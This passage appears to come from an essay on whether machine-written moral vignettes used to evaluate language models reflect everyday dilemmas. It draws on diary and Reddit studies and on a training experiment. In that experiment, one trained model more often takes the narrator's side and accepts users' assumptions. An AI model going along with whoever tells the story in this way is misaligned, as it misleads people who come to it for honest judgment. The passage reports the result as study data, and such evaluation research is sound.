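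Even 1,000 independent stories may not represent the dilemmas people face in life, because the prompt can determine what kind of conflict the model writes. *MoReBench* (2025) had a model rewrite scenarios to "heighten the tension" by adding conflicting loyalties, legal risks and time pressure until the choice was very hard. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* used a prompt that required several people with opposing interests, and generic names and places without cultural references.

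To find out how vignettes written by a language model differ from ordinary life, researchers need a record of the moral situations people encounter. For *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their smartphones five times a day for three days. Participants reported any moral or immoral act they had committed, experienced, witnessed or heard about in the past hour. They described such an act in 28.9 per cent of their 13,240 responses.

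The next table compares these events with the evenly divided grid of Kilov and colleagues. A story that combines two concerns counts as half a story for each.

| Moral concern | Share of events in daily life | Share of the planned grid |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 50.6% | 20% |
| Fairness | 13.9% | 20% |
| Authority | 5.6% | 20% |
| Sanctity | 5.2% | 20% |
| Loyalty | 4.8% | 20% |
| Honesty, self-discipline and liberty | 19.9% | no separate category |

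Sanctity is about four times as common in the grid as in the diaries, and care is less than half as common. This difference is acceptable in a test designed to cover every concern, but it matters if someone reports the average result as a model's behaviour in moral situations generally. The comparison is rough because the diaries include many acts of kindness that involved no conflict.

Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts more directly in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*. They collected 369,161 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. People sorted 5,090 of the posts into 29 types of dilemma, and a program trained on that sample sorted the rest. A post could belong to several types.

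The most common type, at 44.2 per cent, was doing something that another person in a relationship disapproves of. Failing to do what such a person expects appeared in 24.0 per cent, and telling a potentially hurtful truth in 14.3 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the posts mentioned an identifiable relationship, such as a mother or a boyfriend. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) found that most posts in an earlier collection from the same forum combine at least two topics, such as family and money.

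Stories about "a colleague" or "a stranger" leave out much of this. A person who refuses to lend her sister money may be thinking of 20 years of earlier loans, and an 80-word story about "a relative" doesn't include them. People on the forum also usually ask about something they have already done, while readers of most vignettes choose which of two things to do next.

Posts on the forum are also a selective sample. About 44 per cent of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29, and people may not post about extreme or clearly wrong acts. Yudkin and colleagues therefore asked a representative sample of 510 Americans to describe a time when they had worried about being in the wrong. The types of dilemma that were common on the forum also tended to be common in this sample (a correlation of 0.73), although unintended harm was now the most common. This suggests the broad pattern isn't limited to Reddit,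 at least within the United States.

### Filters that leave out ordinary conflicts

Yudkin and colleagues also scored the posts with a dictionary of moral vocabulary based on the same five concerns. Several types of dilemma, including betraying a secret and failing to do what someone in a relationship expects, correlated below 0.1 with every concern. Kilov and colleagues appear to have screened their vignettes with the same dictionary. A plainly worded story about a daughter who skips her mother's birthday might fail that screening, even though such conflicts are among the most common in daily life.

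The problem may lie more with the word counts than with the theory behind the dictionary. When people sorted the events in the diary study, they placed 80.1 per cent of them under the five concerns. Human readers can see that a missed birthday hurts someone even if the text never uses the word "harm".

Researchers can partly correct for the wrong mix by weighting each type of story by how often it occurs. Suppose a set contains equal numbers of stories about care, fairness and sanctity, and a model intervenes in 80, 60 and 20 per cent of them. The simple average is 53 per cent. Weighting the three types by their shares in the diaries raises the average to 72 per cent, because care is much more common. But weighting can't add situations that the generator never wrote, and it makes the result depend heavily on the most common types.

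The right weights also depend on the purpose. A company whose chatbot gives personal advice should use the questions its customers ask, which may resemble neither the diaries nor the forum. If a hospital cares most about a decision that comes up once a year, a set full of rare emergencies would be more useful than a representative sample of ordinary days.

Some researchers use real posts instead of generated stories. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) has 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum, each with the range of verdicts people gave. Real posts solve much of the realism problem, but they may already be in the models' training data. Chiu and colleagues give privacy as a reason for generating their everyday dilemmas, since people who ask strangers for advice may not expect researchers to reuse their posts.

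### No event behind the text

Foot wrote about a real case in which shipwrecked sailors killed their cabin boy, so she could add that they were rescued soon afterwards. Anyone who says the sailors had no other hope has to account for the rescue. Lena's customer is invented, so nobody can find out whether he would really have taken his business elsewhere.

The tram case is also invented, but Foot didn't present it as typical of real life. An everyday vignette is easier to mistake for a typical case. The language model can supply the customer's emails and the firm's accounts on request, but it would be inventing those too, so they can't show that the original story was wrong about how customers behave.

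A researcher can check whether the plan in a real case worked and whether someone had overlooked another option. Körner and Deutsch could use history to check their dilemmas this way. An outcome can correct the factual beliefs that the moral answer depends on, such as the chance that a sacrifice will save anyone. It doesn't settle the moral question, since a reasonable decision can end badly.

When there are no outcomes to compare answers with, researchers often check whether the answers are consistent, partly because there is no agreed list of correct moral features. Kilov and colleagues did this by adding irrelevant details to their stories. They assume, based on earlier studies, that the model's answers to the plain stories are good. If this is false, a model could pass by making the same mistake with and without the details.

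De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues show that consistency can improve while other signs of good judgment get worse. They trained a small Gemma model to argue about dilemmas from the four novels, using the model's own preferences between its arguments as the reward. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of ambiguous cases. After training, this fell to 6.6 per cent. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables also fell, from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent, and it accepted the assumptions in users' questions somewhat more often.

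The researchers repeated the training with machine-written dilemmas to see whether the literary source mattered. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, from the model trained on the novels.

| Measure | Difference after training on machine-written dilemmas | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options were reversed | +1.0 | −0.9 to 3.1 |
| Took the side of whoever told the story | +4.6 | 2.6 to 6.9 |
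| Gave indirect answers | +5.6 | 3.7 to 7.6 |

Although the second result seems to favour literature, the researchers credit the novels only with more direct answers, because a third model, trained on the novels with a different technical setting, also took the narrator's side more often (by 3.7 points). They trained each model once, and the intervals don't account for chance differences between training runs.

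This is little evidence that dilemmas from novels make better training material, and even less evidence about their use as tests. It also can't show what a real event would add, because Victor Hugo invented his outcomes too. The novels do offer plots that someone worked out for another purpose, before anyone wanted a dilemma from them.

The same study used a logic program to check that each dilemma was a real conflict. A model translated the story into formal statements, and the program tested whether anyone could fulfil both duties at once. In 20 of the first 130 machine-written dilemmas, it was possible to fulfil both. The check is useful for catching false dilemmas, but it tests only the translation of the story. If the model leaves out an option that any manager would think of, the program will still report a conflict.

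To measure what invented vignettes leave out, researchers could start from closed cases with good records, such as layoffs at real firms. A language model would turn half of the records into vignettes that stop just before the decision, and would invent a matching set on the same topics. Respondents would say what the manager should do, how likely each result is and what else she could try. If respondents suggest many more workable alternatives for the recorded cases, or answer the moral question differently for the two sets, the invented vignettes probably leave something out.

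The records would also show whether the respondents' forecasts were accurate, provided the cases are too obscure for a model to have read about them. Even then, they would show only what followed from the option the manager chose. If she dismissed the mechanic and the customer stayed, the records may not show whether the customer would have stayed had she kept the mechanic.
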